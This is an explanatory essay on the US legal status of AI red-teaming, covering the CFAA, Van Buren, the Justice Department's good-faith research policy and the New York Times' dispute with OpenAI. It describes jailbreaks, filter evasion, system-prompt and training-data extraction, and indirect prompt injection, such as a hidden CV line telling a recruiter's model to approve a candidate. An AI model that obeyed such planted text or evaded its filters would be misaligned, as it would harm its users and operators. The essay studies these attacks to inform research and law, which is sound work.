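# Whether security research that uses AI systems in unintended ways is legally protected

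## Unintended use of an AI system, and what legal protection can mean

Security research is the search for flaws in computer systems by people who want those flaws fixed. When the system is a chatbot or another product built on a large language model (a program trained on enormous amounts of text to continue the text it receives), much of this work consists of typing requests that get the product to do something its maker tried to prevent, then reporting what happened. The tester usually has an ordinary account and steals no password. Yet the makers' terms often forbid this kind of testing, and the main US anti-hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), dates from 1986, before it was possible to attack a computer by chatting with it.

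People in the field call this work red teaming, which means testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) explains that a red team in traditional security had permission to attack, but in AI the term also covers outsiders who may not have permission. US prosecutors and copyright officials use the phrase "good-faith security research" for the testing they are willing to tolerate. It means testing for flaws to improve security or safety, in a way that avoids harm.

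Unintended use is much broader. It means using an accessible AI system in a way its maker did not design for or does not want, whether or not the law forbids it. Examples include getting a shop's customer-service bot to write a sonnet and getting it to print another customer's address.

### One request on its way through the system

Suppose a tenant asks an AI assistant to go through the morning's emails and answer the one from the landlord.

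A tester first needs an account. Anybody can use a search engine without one, but the prominent AI models require it, which Longpre and colleagues observe gives developers more control over who gets access. Signing up typically means giving an email address and a payment card, and accepting the terms of service, which are the contract between user and company. The contract comes with a usage policy that lists what users may not do or ask for, and the list generally covers more than what is already illegal. Breaking the policy breaks the contract. A tester can therefore depart from what the company intends before entering a prompt, by signing up under a false name or by opening a new account after the company has closed the old one.

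The message next reaches a safety filter, which is software or training meant to stop a model from receiving or producing certain content. Some filters are separate programs. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes small AI classifiers that look for dangerous biology in users' requests to Anthropic's Fable 5 model and in its responses. When a classifier flags something, the system passes the request to Opus 5, a model with less biological ability. An email about rent will pass the filter. At this stage, a tester tries to word a request so that the filter misses it when it should catch it.

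User input that gets past the filter reaches the model together with a system prompt, the hidden instructions that a company places before the user's own words. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, these supply up-to-date information and encourage certain behaviour, such as discussing topics factually. They are not always fully hidden. Anthropic publishes one version of the core prompt for its chat products, and Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, compared that text with the model's answers about its instructions. Willison asked Fable 5.1 about a tool for ending conversations that the published prompt no longer mentioned. The answer still gave rules for the tool, and attributed them to further blocks of instructions outside the published text. A model's account of its own instructions can be wrong, but Willison got this one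 just by asking. A more determined tester can try to obtain the whole prompt, or to make the model disregard it.

The model then processes the system prompt, the conversation and the request as one text. Its maker has trained it to give some parts priority. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) gives the order as system, developer, user, tool. The developer is whoever built the product on top of the model, and a tool is a program the model can call. The Model Spec, OpenAI's public statement of how it intends its models to behave, also has a framework of this kind at its core, called the Chain of Command.

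Training of this sort reduces failures but does not eliminate them. In one of OpenAI's internal tests, on conflicts between developer and user instructions, extra training raised a small model's score from 0.83 to 0.95. Failures remain because, as David C points out in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, a language model has no built-in distinction between instructions and data. It only predicts the next fragment of text from all the text so far.

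To answer the landlord, the model has to act as an agent, which means it can take steps such as searching an inbox or sending a message. The results of each tool it calls come back to it as text, so the landlord's email arrives in the same stream as the instructions from the company and the tenant. If a stranger's email contains a sentence that reads like an order, the model may carry it out. Planting such a sentence is therefore another way for a tester to attack the system. An output filter may still check the draft reply, and the company may keep a log of the whole exchange, in which a tester who behaves like an attacker will look like one. NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, lists monitoring among the defences, along with identity checks and bans for users whose intentions appear malicious.

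### Jailbreaks, injections and extraction

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its maker trained or instructed it to refuse. Prompt injection is text that makes a model depart from its instructions. An input that overrides the system prompt to obtain forbidden content is both.

Who supplies the text matters more for legal purposes. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types it as a user of the system. In indirect prompt injection, the model reads it in a page, file or message, and the attacker may not have an account. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line of text in a CV, which the recruiter's model treats as an instruction to approve the candidate. NIST notes that in many indirect attacks the person harmed is the system's user. Indirect injection can therefore involve people who have not agreed to anything, whereas direct injection on one's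 own account mostly concerns the tester and the company.

In August 2026, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that ranks software risks, put prompt injection at the top of its list for language-model applications for the third year running. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* describes the number of recorded incidents as relatively low. David C doubts that anyone will ever fix the flaw completely, and advises builders to limit what a manipulated model can do. In security research, the tester usually reports a flaw and the maker removes it, but with prompt injection the maker may only be able to make the flaw rarer or less harmful.

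Extraction means getting a model to output text that it contains but should not reveal. Some of that text is hidden, such as the system prompt or documents that the product gives the model for a task. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* reports that the 2026 edition of OWASP's list renamed "system prompt leakage" to "hidden context exposure" to cover any such material that an attacker can read back. Other text consists of memorised fragments of training data, which the model can reproduce word for word.

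Neither kind is rare. NIST cites work in which a small, fixed set of queries recovered more than 60% of system prompts for certain pairings of model and dataset. It also cites results in which some models revealed details such as email addresses at rates above 8%. But models also attach details to the wrong person. A researcher who obtains a name and a phone number can't tell from the output whether they belong together, and checking requires handling someone's personal data.

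### Five cases

The legal position depends heavily on what exactly the tester does, and five cases mark out the range.

- Case 1: A researcher with an ordinary paid account gets a chatbot to give content that its filters should refuse. The researcher uses no one else's account and sees no one else's data.
- Case 2: The same researcher gets a product to reveal its system prompt. The company may regard the text as a commercial secret, or may have published most of it already.
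- Case 3: The researcher gets a model to reveal personal data from its training data, or another user's data. The people concerned have no part in the test and probably never hear of it.
- Case 4: The researcher plants text that makes an AI agent act against its instructions, first on the researcher's own test account, then on a stranger's. The technique is identical both times, but the stranger has not consented.
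- Case 5: After a ban, the researcher opens a new account under a false name and goes on testing. By now the company has made its objection plain.

A real case resembles the start of Case 5. Longpre and colleagues report that the image-generation company Midjourney repeatedly suspended, without warning or explanation, an artist who was showing that its product reproduced existing works. Blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open new accounts, and the artist lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions. Reid Southen co-wrote both the findings on Midjourney and the Longpre paper, so this account comes from one side of the dispute.

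### Unwanted, forbidden, blocked, unlawful

Four questions about a use of an AI system are easy to confuse: whether the maker intended it, whether the maker's terms forbid it, whether a technical barrier blocks it, and whether the law forbids it. The answer to one does not settle any of the others, so a use the maker did not want is not necessarily hacking.

A use can be unintended without breaking the provider's terms. A shop may not intend its bot to write sonnets, but its terms may well not mention poetry. Terms can also forbid something that no technical barrier prevents, as when a company bans false names but never checks them. And some barriers block harmless uses. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, including harmless ones. An August 2026 revision cut diversions to the weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests, but the filter still has a safety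 margin, so some questions that are very likely harmless trigger it. A student who rewords a question about vaccines until it gets through has bypassed a barrier without seeking anything dangerous.

The law can forbid requesting content that an AI system freely provides. Longpre and colleagues warn that knowingly asking a model for certain kinds of content is illegal in some jurisdictions, particularly with image and video generators, and that calling the request a test does not change this. In those cases, the request is illegal whether or not the product has a filter.

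For years, it was unclear whether violating a system's terms of service also broke the law. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020) warned that a legitimate user could violate the CFAA just by testing a system in ways its terms prohibited, and US appeals courts disagreed about this. The Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Van Buren v. United States* removed most of that risk. According to *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025), people who have at least some access to a system do not face CFAA liability for using it in ways the owner dislikes, but other claims, including breach of contract, have begun to replace CFAA claims. The Court also did not hold that only technical restrictions count under the CFAA. A safety filter is an unusual technical restriction because the person it blocks already has an account and the right to enter prompts.

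### What can happen to a tester, and what stands in the way

A criminal charge is a government's accusation that someone has committed a crime, and a conviction can bring a fine, prison and a criminal record. In a civil suit, a private party, such as the company, asks a court to order the tester to pay money or to stop. Breach of contract, which means breaking terms one has accepted, is a ground for a civil suit but is not in itself a crime. The company can ban an account, which cuts off access, without going to court.

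The ban is the most likely of these. *A Researcher's Guide to Some Legal Risks of Security Research* (Park and Albert, 2024) explains that damages for a minor breach of terms would typically be small, so a company that discovers one will more often disable the account than sue. Longpre and colleagues know of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended accounts during public-interest research. They withhold most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so outsiders cannot check these reports.

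Protection comes in grades. From strongest to weakest:

1. The act is lawful. No prosecutor or company has a case, whatever they think of the research. Testing that touches only the researcher's own devices, for instance, generally falls outside the CFAA.
2. A statute excuses the act. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which bans breaking technical controls on access to copyrighted works, has exemptions for some security research. The CFAA has no research exemption, and an excuse under one law gives no cover under the other.
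3. Prosecutors decline to charge it. The US Justice Department has advised its lawyers since 2022 not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. Courts need not follow that guidance, and a company can still sue.
4. The company promises not to sue. This is one form of safe harbor, a rule or promise that conduct meeting stated conditions will not lead to liability or punishment. It binds the company that made it and nobody else, so it can't stop a prosecutor.
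5. Nobody has yet objected. Park and Albert note that vendors often find a lawsuit not worth the expense or the bad publicity. A researcher in this position is relying on other people's patience, and a university's lawyers may refuse to rely on it.

This order reflects how hard each protection is to take away more than how much trouble it saves. A company can close the account of a customer who has broken no law, so even the strongest protection does not prevent the most common sanction. Longpre and colleagues therefore ask companies for two separate commitments, a legal safe harbor against lawsuits and a "technical safe harbor" against suspensions. The second may well matter more to a laboratory whose other research runs on the same account.

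## Whether such probing counts as good-faith security research

The case for counting such testing as security research has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Security research is testing a system for flaws so that someone can fix them.
2. A model that a user can talk out of its instructions has a flaw.
3. Flaws of this kind show only when somebody uses the system as its maker did not intend.
4. Unintended use is therefore a method of security research, and no sign of wrongdoing.

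The first premise is roughly right, although prompt injection may never have a complete fix. This weakens the argument only slightly, because US officials count investigating a flaw as research whether or not a fix follows.

The second premise is true of flaws in general but less clearly true of security flaws. If a customer persuades a shop's bot to write a sonnet, the bot has departed from its instructions and the shop may want to prevent this, but nobody is less secure as a result.

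The third premise is too strong. Willison obtained hidden instructions just by asking for them, and an employer who uses a screening tool exactly as intended may notice that it favors men. NextJenSecurity's *Accepted Practices for Good-Faith Security Research* (2026), a guide for testers, urges lawmakers to provide for people who find flaws by accident, including small children playing games. Still, asking a chatbot for recipes will not reveal whether its weapons filter works. Somebody has to behave like an adversary to find that out, so the argument still holds if "only" is changed to "often". But a company can attack its own product or hire people to do so, and the premises do not show that uninvited outsiders must do it too.

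The stated conclusion is too strong. The argument shows only that using a system in ways its makers did not intend proves neither guilt nor innocence. Thieves do this too, and NextJenSecurity concedes that defenders and attackers may do much the same things and that honest research can easily look malicious. To tell defenders from attackers, an official has to look at what the tester was trying to do, how carefully they did it and what became of the findings.

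### The US definition

The definition US officials use has a condition for each of these. *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases* gives it in the department's 2022 guidance to prosecutors. As NextJenSecurity explains, the department took it from the Register of Copyrights, the head of the US Copyright Office, who had recommended it in October 2021 for the research exemption to Section 1201.

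The first condition is that the tester must access the computer "solely" for good-faith testing, investigation or correction of "a security flaw or vulnerability". Both quoted terms, discussed separately below, cause problems for AI research.

The second condition is that the tester must work in a manner "designed to avoid any harm to individuals or the public". "Any harm" is strict, but a tester who took sensible precautions and then had an accident can arguably still qualify, because the work only has to be "designed" to avoid harm. The copyright rule differs here by one word. TLPC's *Section 1201 Security Research Exemption*, from a law clinic at the University of Colorado, gives an earlier text of that rule, which calls for an "environment" designed to avoid harm. "Environment" suggests a laboratory, which suits someone taking apart an insulin pump they have bought, but an outsider can't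 move a hosted chatbot into a laboratory. The Justice Department's "manner" therefore fits AI testing better.

In Case 4, meeting this condition depends largely on whose account the researcher uses. Planting text for an agent on the researcher's own test account exposes nobody else, but doing the same to a stranger exposes them to whatever the agent does next. It is hard to see how that design avoids harm, since a second test account would have shown the same flaw. Case 3 is less clear-cut, because a researcher can hardly find out whether a model leaks personal data without making it leak some. NextJenSecurity advises testers to access only the minimum needed to confirm the flaw, share confidential data only with the system's operator or the information's owner, and delete it afterwards. A researcher who stops after a few phone numbers is in a much better position than one who collects thousands.

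The third condition is that the tester must use the findings "primarily to promote the security or safety" of that class of devices, machines or online services, or of the people who use them. The word "primarily" leaves room for other uses, such as a conference talk. Publication is harder to judge. NextJenSecurity recommends reporting the flaw confidentially to the maker, then waiting a reasonable time that depends partly on the flaw's severity and how difficult it is to mitigate. For an ordinary software bug, the wait usually ends when the maker issues a patch. If the maker can reduce how often a jailbreak works but can't eliminate it, there may be no such date, and the researcher has to decide how much detail will help defenders more than attackers.

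None of the three conditions requires the owner's permission, unlike an older definition in a separate DMCA provision on "security testing", which covers only testing that the owner or operator has authorised. Digital Law Online quotes the congressional report on the bill, which compares such testing to trying a lock, which nobody may do on someone else's door without that person's consent. If prosecutors used the older definition, the argument from unintended use would be of little help to outsiders, because a company could turn any test into bad faith by refusing consent. Under the definition they do use, the company's objection does not settle the matter. This helps the researcher in Case 5, to whom the company has plainly objected. Neither the ban nor the false name rules out good faith, though a prosecutor could treat both as evidence of the researcher's intentions.

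### Security flaws and safety flaws

A tester has to meet both the condition on purpose and the condition on how the findings are used, but only the second mentions safety. A researcher who finds something important for safety may therefore still fall outside the definition because they were not looking for a security flaw.

Suppose a researcher gives an AI hiring assistant pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name, and the assistant ranks the men higher. The employer should know about this bias, but it involves no attacker and reveals no secrets. The Justice Department describes the goals of its anti-hacking enforcement as protecting the "confidentiality, integrity, and availability" of stored information, the three things that computer security traditionally protects. A biased ranking threatens none of them, and neither does a false answer unless somebody planted the falsehood.

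By that standard, Cases 2 and 3 concern confidentiality. Case 4 concerns integrity, because a stranger's text changes what the agent does for its user. Case 1 is harder to classify, because a chatbot that gives a paying customer forbidden content has leaked nobody's data and altered nothing. Yet a safety filter is a control against misuse, and security testers spend much of their time checking whether controls work. NIST takes this view in its 2025 taxonomy of attacks on AI, which adds "misuse enablement" to the three traditional targets. The term means deliberately getting around an owner's restrictions on how a system is used. A researcher in Case 1 can therefore make a respectable argument that a jailbreak exposes a security flaw, though the Justice Department's wording doesn't settle the question.

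Copyrighted text is hard to classify for another reason. A test that makes a model repeat a newspaper article works in much the same way as one that makes it repeat a phone number, and the tester may not know beforehand which will come out. Classifying flaws by mechanism puts the two together, but people who classify them by harm will object that the phone number exposes a person, while the article at most costs a publisher some revenue.

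The term "security flaw" probably does not include bias. The best textual argument that it does is that "safety" must be in the definition for some reason, but the definition's origin explains the word more simply. It comes from a rule about devices and machines, where a security flaw can injure people. For example, a stranger who gets into a car's software may be able to tamper with the brakes. Fixing that flaw promotes safety without making safety a separate subject of research. The department's announcement also supports the narrower reading. Among the acts that do not by themselves warrant charges, it lists creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing and rental websites, which is a standard way to test for discrimination. The department would have had less reason to mention these accounts separately if the definition of security research already covered discrimination studies.

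The narrow reading therefore seems better, and research on bias or falsehood probably falls outside the definition of good-faith security research. Much of that research doesn't need the protection, since asking a hiring tool to rank CVs is very close to the tool's intended use. The exclusion matters when a study depends on a jailbreak or on evading a ban. HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay outsiders for reporting flaws, has written a separate framework for AI research.

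### Mixed motives

Few testers have only one motive. An academic wants a publication, a freelancer wants a bounty (a reward for reporting a flaw), and a start-up may mostly want attention. Read literally, the word "solely" in the Copyright Office's rule excludes all of them. Felten and Halderman, two computer scientists, asked the Office to delete that word and to drop the requirement that researchers use their findings primarily for security or safety. The Register's 2021 definition contains both the word and the requirement.

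A more sensible reading is that "solely" limits what the tester accesses the computer to do, but not the tester's motives for doing it. Companies pay professional testers to break into their systems, and few people would say the fee puts the test in bad faith. The Justice Department's example of bad faith is someone who looks for flaws in order to extort the owner, and who therefore doesn't want the flaw fixed until the owner pays.

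A bounty is different from extortion, but the timing of a request for payment can make the two hard to tell apart. NextJenSecurity warns that a tester who withholds findings until the vendor pays may look like an extortionist, and that even asking for money before the vendor has dealt with the flaw can give that impression. It advises anyone who expects payment to stick to companies that run bounty programmes.

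Competitors have a harder time qualifying as good-faith researchers. The medical-AI company OpenEvidence has sued competitors that it accuses of trying to extract its system prompt. A competitor that obtains such a prompt, as in Case 2, and builds the contents into its own product fails the condition on use, even if the flaw was real. If it reported the leak and used nothing, its commercial interest would be a reason for suspicion but, on the more sensible reading, would not disqualify it.

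Who judges whether the research was done in good faith depends on who brings the complaint. In a federal criminal case, the prosecutor judges first and must consult the Justice Department's computer-crime specialists. Under the policy text that NextJenSecurity reproduces, prosecutors should decline a case if the evidence shows that the defendant's conduct "consisted of" good-faith research and that the defendant intended it. Notes made at the time of the test are useful evidence of intent, and NextJenSecurity recommends keeping them even when a test finds nothing. In a civil suit under the CFAA, the judge has no research exemption to apply. When the sanction is a ban, the company whose product failed the test assesses the tester's motives.

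### OpenAI's claim that the New York Times "hacked" ChatGPT

The best-known accusation of this kind arose in a copyright case. In December 2023, the New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for using its articles to build their AI products. It attached Exhibit J to its complaint, with 100 examples of GPT-4 producing passages from those articles.

OpenAI (2024) responded in February with a brief asking the court to dismiss parts of the suit. It accused the Times of having "paid someone to hack OpenAI's products". According to OpenAI, the hired person needed "tens of thousands of attempts" to get the results, and succeeded only by exploiting a bug with "deceptive prompts" and feeding the model portions of the articles. The prompts broke OpenAI's terms of use, which forbade customers to infringe other people's rights or "extract data". OpenAI also complained that the Times had kept the results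 to itself despite a request to share them, apparently to set up the lawsuit.

Much of what OpenAI said supports the argument for unintended use. It called the behaviour a bug and said it had committed to addressing it, so it agreed that the model had a flaw. It also insisted that "normal people" do not use its products in this way, which is close to the third premise. But it rejected the idea that such probing is innocent.

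Although OpenAI spoke of hacking, its motion to dismiss did not accuse the Times of breaking any anti-hacking law. The federal statutes listed in the brief are copyright provisions and one patent provision, and the rules it accused the newspaper of violating were OpenAI's own terms of use. The closest it came to alleging a crime was a footnote quoting the paper's ethics handbook, which says staff "may not commit illegal acts of any sort". A motion to dismiss responds to the other side's claims, so it would not be expected to include a claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but OpenAI could still have named a computer crime if it thought it was the victim of one.

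In its brief, OpenAI used the accusation for a different purpose, to answer the Times's claim of contributory infringement, which would hold OpenAI responsible for copyright infringement by ChatGPT's users. OpenAI argued that it had no reason to suspect that users were making such copies. If a hired specialist needed thousands of attempts to extract an article, ordinary readers were presumably not doing so casually. OpenAI also pointed out that the copyright holder had authorised the copies in the exhibit. Techdirt's *OpenAI’s Motion To Dismiss Highlights Just How Weak NYT’s Copyright Case* sided with OpenAI on copyright but called the word "hack" "a bit silly".

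In its reply two weeks later, The New York Times (2024) called the claim "as irrelevant as it is false". It said it had given GPT-4 the first few words or sentences of its own articles, and had needed to do so only because OpenAI does not disclose what it trains its models on. The two accounts may both be largely true, since someone could use simple prompts like these thousands of times and keep the hundred best results. In March 2026, OpenAI was still trying to find out. It asked the court for the prompts behind Exhibit J and for permission to question the consultant who had worked on it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026). Plaintiffs have some protection against such requests. Akin Gump's *Court Protects AI Prompt Testing as Work Product in Copyright Suit* (2026) describes a 2024 decision in *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a similar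 case in California, where the court treated the plaintiffs' test prompts as work product, meaning material prepared for litigation that the other side normally can't demand.

This secrecy is one reason to doubt that the Times was doing security research in the Justice Department's sense. A security researcher would normally give the maker everything it needs to reproduce the flaw. The Times wanted to know whether OpenAI had copied its articles, and it used the answer to sue. But falling outside the definition does not make the testing wrongful. People often gather evidence for lawsuits, and it is hard to see what harm a newspaper does to the public by obtaining its own articles. The definition identifies testers whom prosecutors should leave alone even if they may have broken an anti-hacking law, so someone who has broken no such law does not need to meet it.

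Judge Sidney Stein ruled on OpenAI's motion in April 2025. He dismissed some claims, including unfair competition by misappropriation, as IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025) reports, but he let the contributory infringement claims proceed. Bloomberg Law's *Examples Boosted News Outlets’ OpenAI Claims, Judge Says* (2025) attributes that result to the newspapers' examples and their allegations of "widely publicized" infringement by users. So the outputs that OpenAI had attributed to hacking helped the contributory infringement claims survive. The ruling did not decide OpenAI's hacking allegation, because a judge at that stage has to accept the plaintiff's factual allegations as true, and how the Times got its examples was still in dispute.

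The publishers then sought 20 million ChatGPT logs, partly to rebut the hacking claim, according to a news story carried by LexisNexis. OpenAI objected that 99.99% of the transcripts had nothing to do with the case and that handing them over would expose confidential information about users. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that Stein upheld the orders to produce them. In March 2026, magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) explains that these dated from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop its models from reproducing protected books and articles. The filter was a defence against the kind of flaw that Exhibit J showed, whatever the Times's motive for showing it.

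The hacking accusation mattered most to the newspapers' contributory infringement claim, which they abandoned after the Supreme Court's decision in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*, as ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026) recounts. The remaining argument is about how typical the outputs are. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) summarises an October brief in which OpenAI reported that its expert had found 24 verbatim reproductions in a sample of 20 million conversations, or about one in every 830,000. The law professor Sag (2026), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, argued that the court should consider outputs "under realistic conditions" when deciding whether training a model puts the articles to a new purpose, which is part of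 the fair use test. The parties were still waiting for a ruling in early November, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

Testing ChatGPT under realistic conditions may be a fair way to measure its effect on the market for newspapers, but it is a poor test of security. OpenAI's figure measures how often copied text appeared in a sample of users' conversations. A security tester wants to know what a determined person can get, and needing tens of thousands of attempts will not necessarily deter an attacker who can automate them.

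## Authorised and unauthorised access in US anti-hacking law

Most offences under the CFAA depend on whether a person had "authorization" to use a computer. Congress never defined that word. Judges have been interpreting it since at least 1991, and their interpretations are not all consistent.

### What a prosecutor or a company has to prove

The offence most likely to concern a tester is in subsection (a)(2)(C) of the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure § 1030*. A person commits it by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization", or by exceeding authorised access, and thereby obtaining information from a "protected computer".

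Most of these elements are easy to meet. A "protected computer" is any computer used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce, including some outside the United States, and it needs no special security. In *Van Buren v. United States*, Justice Barrett (2021) wrote for the Supreme Court that the term covers at least every computer that connects to the internet. Reading information counts as obtaining it, according to the Senate report on the 1986 act. The word "intentionally" does exclude accidents, and Congress chose it in 1986 partly to protect people who stumble into someone else's files.

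So the dispute is nearly always about access. A person with no permission to use the computer acts "without authorization", while a person with permission "exceeds authorized access" by using it to obtain or alter information that they are "not entitled so to obtain or alter". The prosecutor need not prove harm or a bad motive. A first offence carries up to a year in prison, or up to five years if the person acted for commercial advantage or private financial gain, furthered another crime or civil wrong, or obtained information worth more than $5,000. Freelancers hoping for a bounty might worry that it would count as "private financial gain".

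Section 1030(a)(5) contains three more offences, which concern damage. The statute defines damage as impairment to the "integrity or availability" of data, programs or systems, so a leak that changes nothing does not qualify.

| Offence | What the person does | Damage | Longest usual prison term, first offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a)(5)(A) | Knowingly sends a program, information, code or command | Intentional | 10 years |
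| (a)(5)(B) | Intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation | Reckless | 5 years |
| (a)(5)(C) | Intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation | Any damage, plus financial loss | 1 year |

The five- and ten-year prison terms apply only if the offence has a serious consequence, such as $5,000 in losses within a year, a physical injury or damage to ten computers. Otherwise the maximum is one year.

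A customer with a valid account can commit offence (A) by sending a command meant to break something, because the offence does not require unauthorised access. Offences (B) and (C) apply only to people who access the computer "without authorization", so they do not cover a customer who merely exceeds their authorised access.

A company that has suffered damage or loss can also sue under the CFAA, but only in certain circumstances. An AI company could most easily show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. Loss includes the reasonable cost of responding to an offence and assessing the damage. When Facebook sued Power Ventures, its losses included the cost of technical blocks and of negotiating with Power, according to Proskauer's *CFAA Double Feature* (2016). At the rates that engineers and lawyers charge, $5,000 is easy to reach. But a tester could argue from *Van Buren* that staff time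 spent reading embarrassing transcripts doesn't qualify, because Barrett described the definitions of damage and loss as focused on "technological harms" such as corrupted files.

### From intended function to closed gates

The broadest test of authorisation comes from *United States v. Morris* (1991), decided by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell, wrote a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another, to expose poor security on computer networks. He designed it to spread quietly and released it in November 1988. But he misjudged how often it would copy itself, and computers crashed at universities, military sites and medical research facilities. Dealing with the worm cost each site between $200 and more than $53,000.

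Morris had accounts at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley, which allowed him to send email to other computers on the network and look up their users. He argued that he had at most exceeded his authorisation, which the offence he was charged with did not cover. The judges disagreed because the worm exploited bugs in the email and lookup programs, and Morris had not used the programs "in any way related to their intended function". He received three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

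The court relied on the worm's password guessing and its spread to computers on which Morris had no account, as well as on the phrase about intended function. Read alone, that phrase would make most adversarial testing a crime. With the other facts included, a judge can agree that Morris broke into those computers without accepting that every unintended use of a program is a break-in. *Morris* is harder to distinguish on motive, because his wish to reveal security flaws did not prevent his conviction.

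Other cases concerned people who were allowed to see information but broke a rule about how to use it. David Nosal left the executive search firm Korn/Ferry and persuaded former colleagues to help him start a competitor. According to the law firm Brooks Pierce, they used their own logins to download names and contact details from a confidential database. They were allowed to use the database, but company policy forbade them to disclose its contents. In 2012 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled that the colleagues had not exceeded authorised access. It held that the phrase covers violations of restrictions on access to information, "and not restrictions on its use" (quoted in Willamette Law Online, *United States v. Nosal*, 2012).

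Other appeals courts took a broader view, which left researchers unsure whether breaking a website's terms was a crime. In *Sandvig v. Barr*, academics wanted to test whether job websites' algorithms discriminated by race or sex by creating fictitious profiles, but the sites' terms banned false information. Before running the tests, they sued the government, arguing that the CFAA exposed them to prosecution for work that the First Amendment protected. In March 2020 Judge John Bates of the federal district court in Washington, DC, held that merely breaking such terms did not violate the CFAA, so he did not need to decide the constitutional question. He was reluctant to let each website decide what counts as a crime. His ruling did not bind other judges, though, and the academics had reason to fear prosecution. Barrett's opinion in *Van Buren* cites testimony from *Sandvig* in which the Justice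 Department indicated that it could prosecute breaches of terms that caused minimal harm.

*Van Buren* settled most of this dispute the following year. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, agreed during an FBI sting to look up a licence plate in a police database for around $5,000. He used his own valid login, but his department allowed searches only for police work. A jury convicted him under the CFAA, and the judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction by six votes to three.

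In Barrett's example, an employee who may open Folder Y does not violate the CFAA by taking a document from it for a forbidden purpose, but does violate it by opening Folder X, which is off limits. She called this a "gates-up-or-down inquiry", in which a person either can or cannot enter a system or a particular area inside it. The government's reading would have criminalised sending personal email from work and using a pseudonym on Facebook. It would also have made guilt depend on wording, because an employer can write much the same rule as a limit on access or on use.

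On this approach, a bad purpose does not turn permitted access into a crime. By the same logic, researchers who access a system without permission cannot rely on a good purpose to make that access authorised.

### What counts as a gate

In footnote 8 of *Van Buren*, the Court left open whether only technical barriers can be gates or whether judges should also look at "limits contained in contracts or policies". This is odd, since Van Buren had broken a policy and won. Orin Kerr, a law professor and former computer-crime prosecutor who had urged the Court to count only technical barriers, was also puzzled by it in *The Supreme Court Reins In the CFAA in Van Buren* (2021). He thinks the best test is authentication, meaning a check such as a password that establishes who may enter, and footnote 9 gives that view some support. But he also thinks lower courts still have to separate real barriers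 from what he calls "speed bumps", and that the difference depends partly on what people generally regard as an invasion of private space.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reads footnote 8 narrowly. As EFF points out, the Court refused to let the wording of a policy decide whether someone had committed a crime, so a company should not easily get around the ruling by redrafting its terms. Project DISCO's *So, the Supreme Court Preserves Security Research from the CFAA* is less reassuring. It suggests that contractual limits might bind insiders, who agree to rules through employment or a commercial transaction, while outsiders, who have agreed to nothing, would face liability only for crossing a technical barrier. An AI tester with a paid account is an outsider in the ordinary sense, but has accepted the company's terms and so could be treated as an insider. EFF's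 reading fits the opinion better, because if breaking agreed terms were enough for liability, the Facebook user with a pseudonym would be a criminal.

The data company hiQ collected information from LinkedIn profiles that were open to anyone, and continued after LinkedIn demanded that it stop. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit held that collecting publicly available data is not access "without authorization". But the trial court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping and using fake profiles, according to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), a guide to recent cases by the law firm Ropes & Gray. The case ended in December 2022 with a consent judgment, a court order on terms the parties had agreed, which included $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ. A contract claim like this could ruin a researcher without a corporate budget, even if the hacking claim failed.

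### Bugs in systems that anyone may use

A gambler and a spyware company both exploited flaws in systems that were open to them. Their cases show how much unintended use can differ from unauthorised access.

The gambler, John Kane, found a bug in a popular video poker machine. After winning a hand at low stakes, he could press a particular sequence of buttons, switch the machine to higher stakes and collect the win again at the higher rate. Kane and a friend, Andre Nestor, won hundreds of thousands of dollars this way. In *United States v. Kane*, federal prosecutors in Nevada charged them with violating the CFAA and conspiring to commit wire fraud. The defence argued that they had only pressed buttons any player was entitled to press. Prosecutors dropped the hacking charge in 2013, after the judge asked them to justify it in light of *Nosal*, and later dropped the fraud charge too.

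The maker clearly did not intend its machine to pay the same win twice, but Kane did not open the machine, borrow anyone's password or reach any information reserved for the casino. If he did something wrong, it was closer to cheating than to breaking in. The case is weak precedent because no appeals court ruled on the charge.

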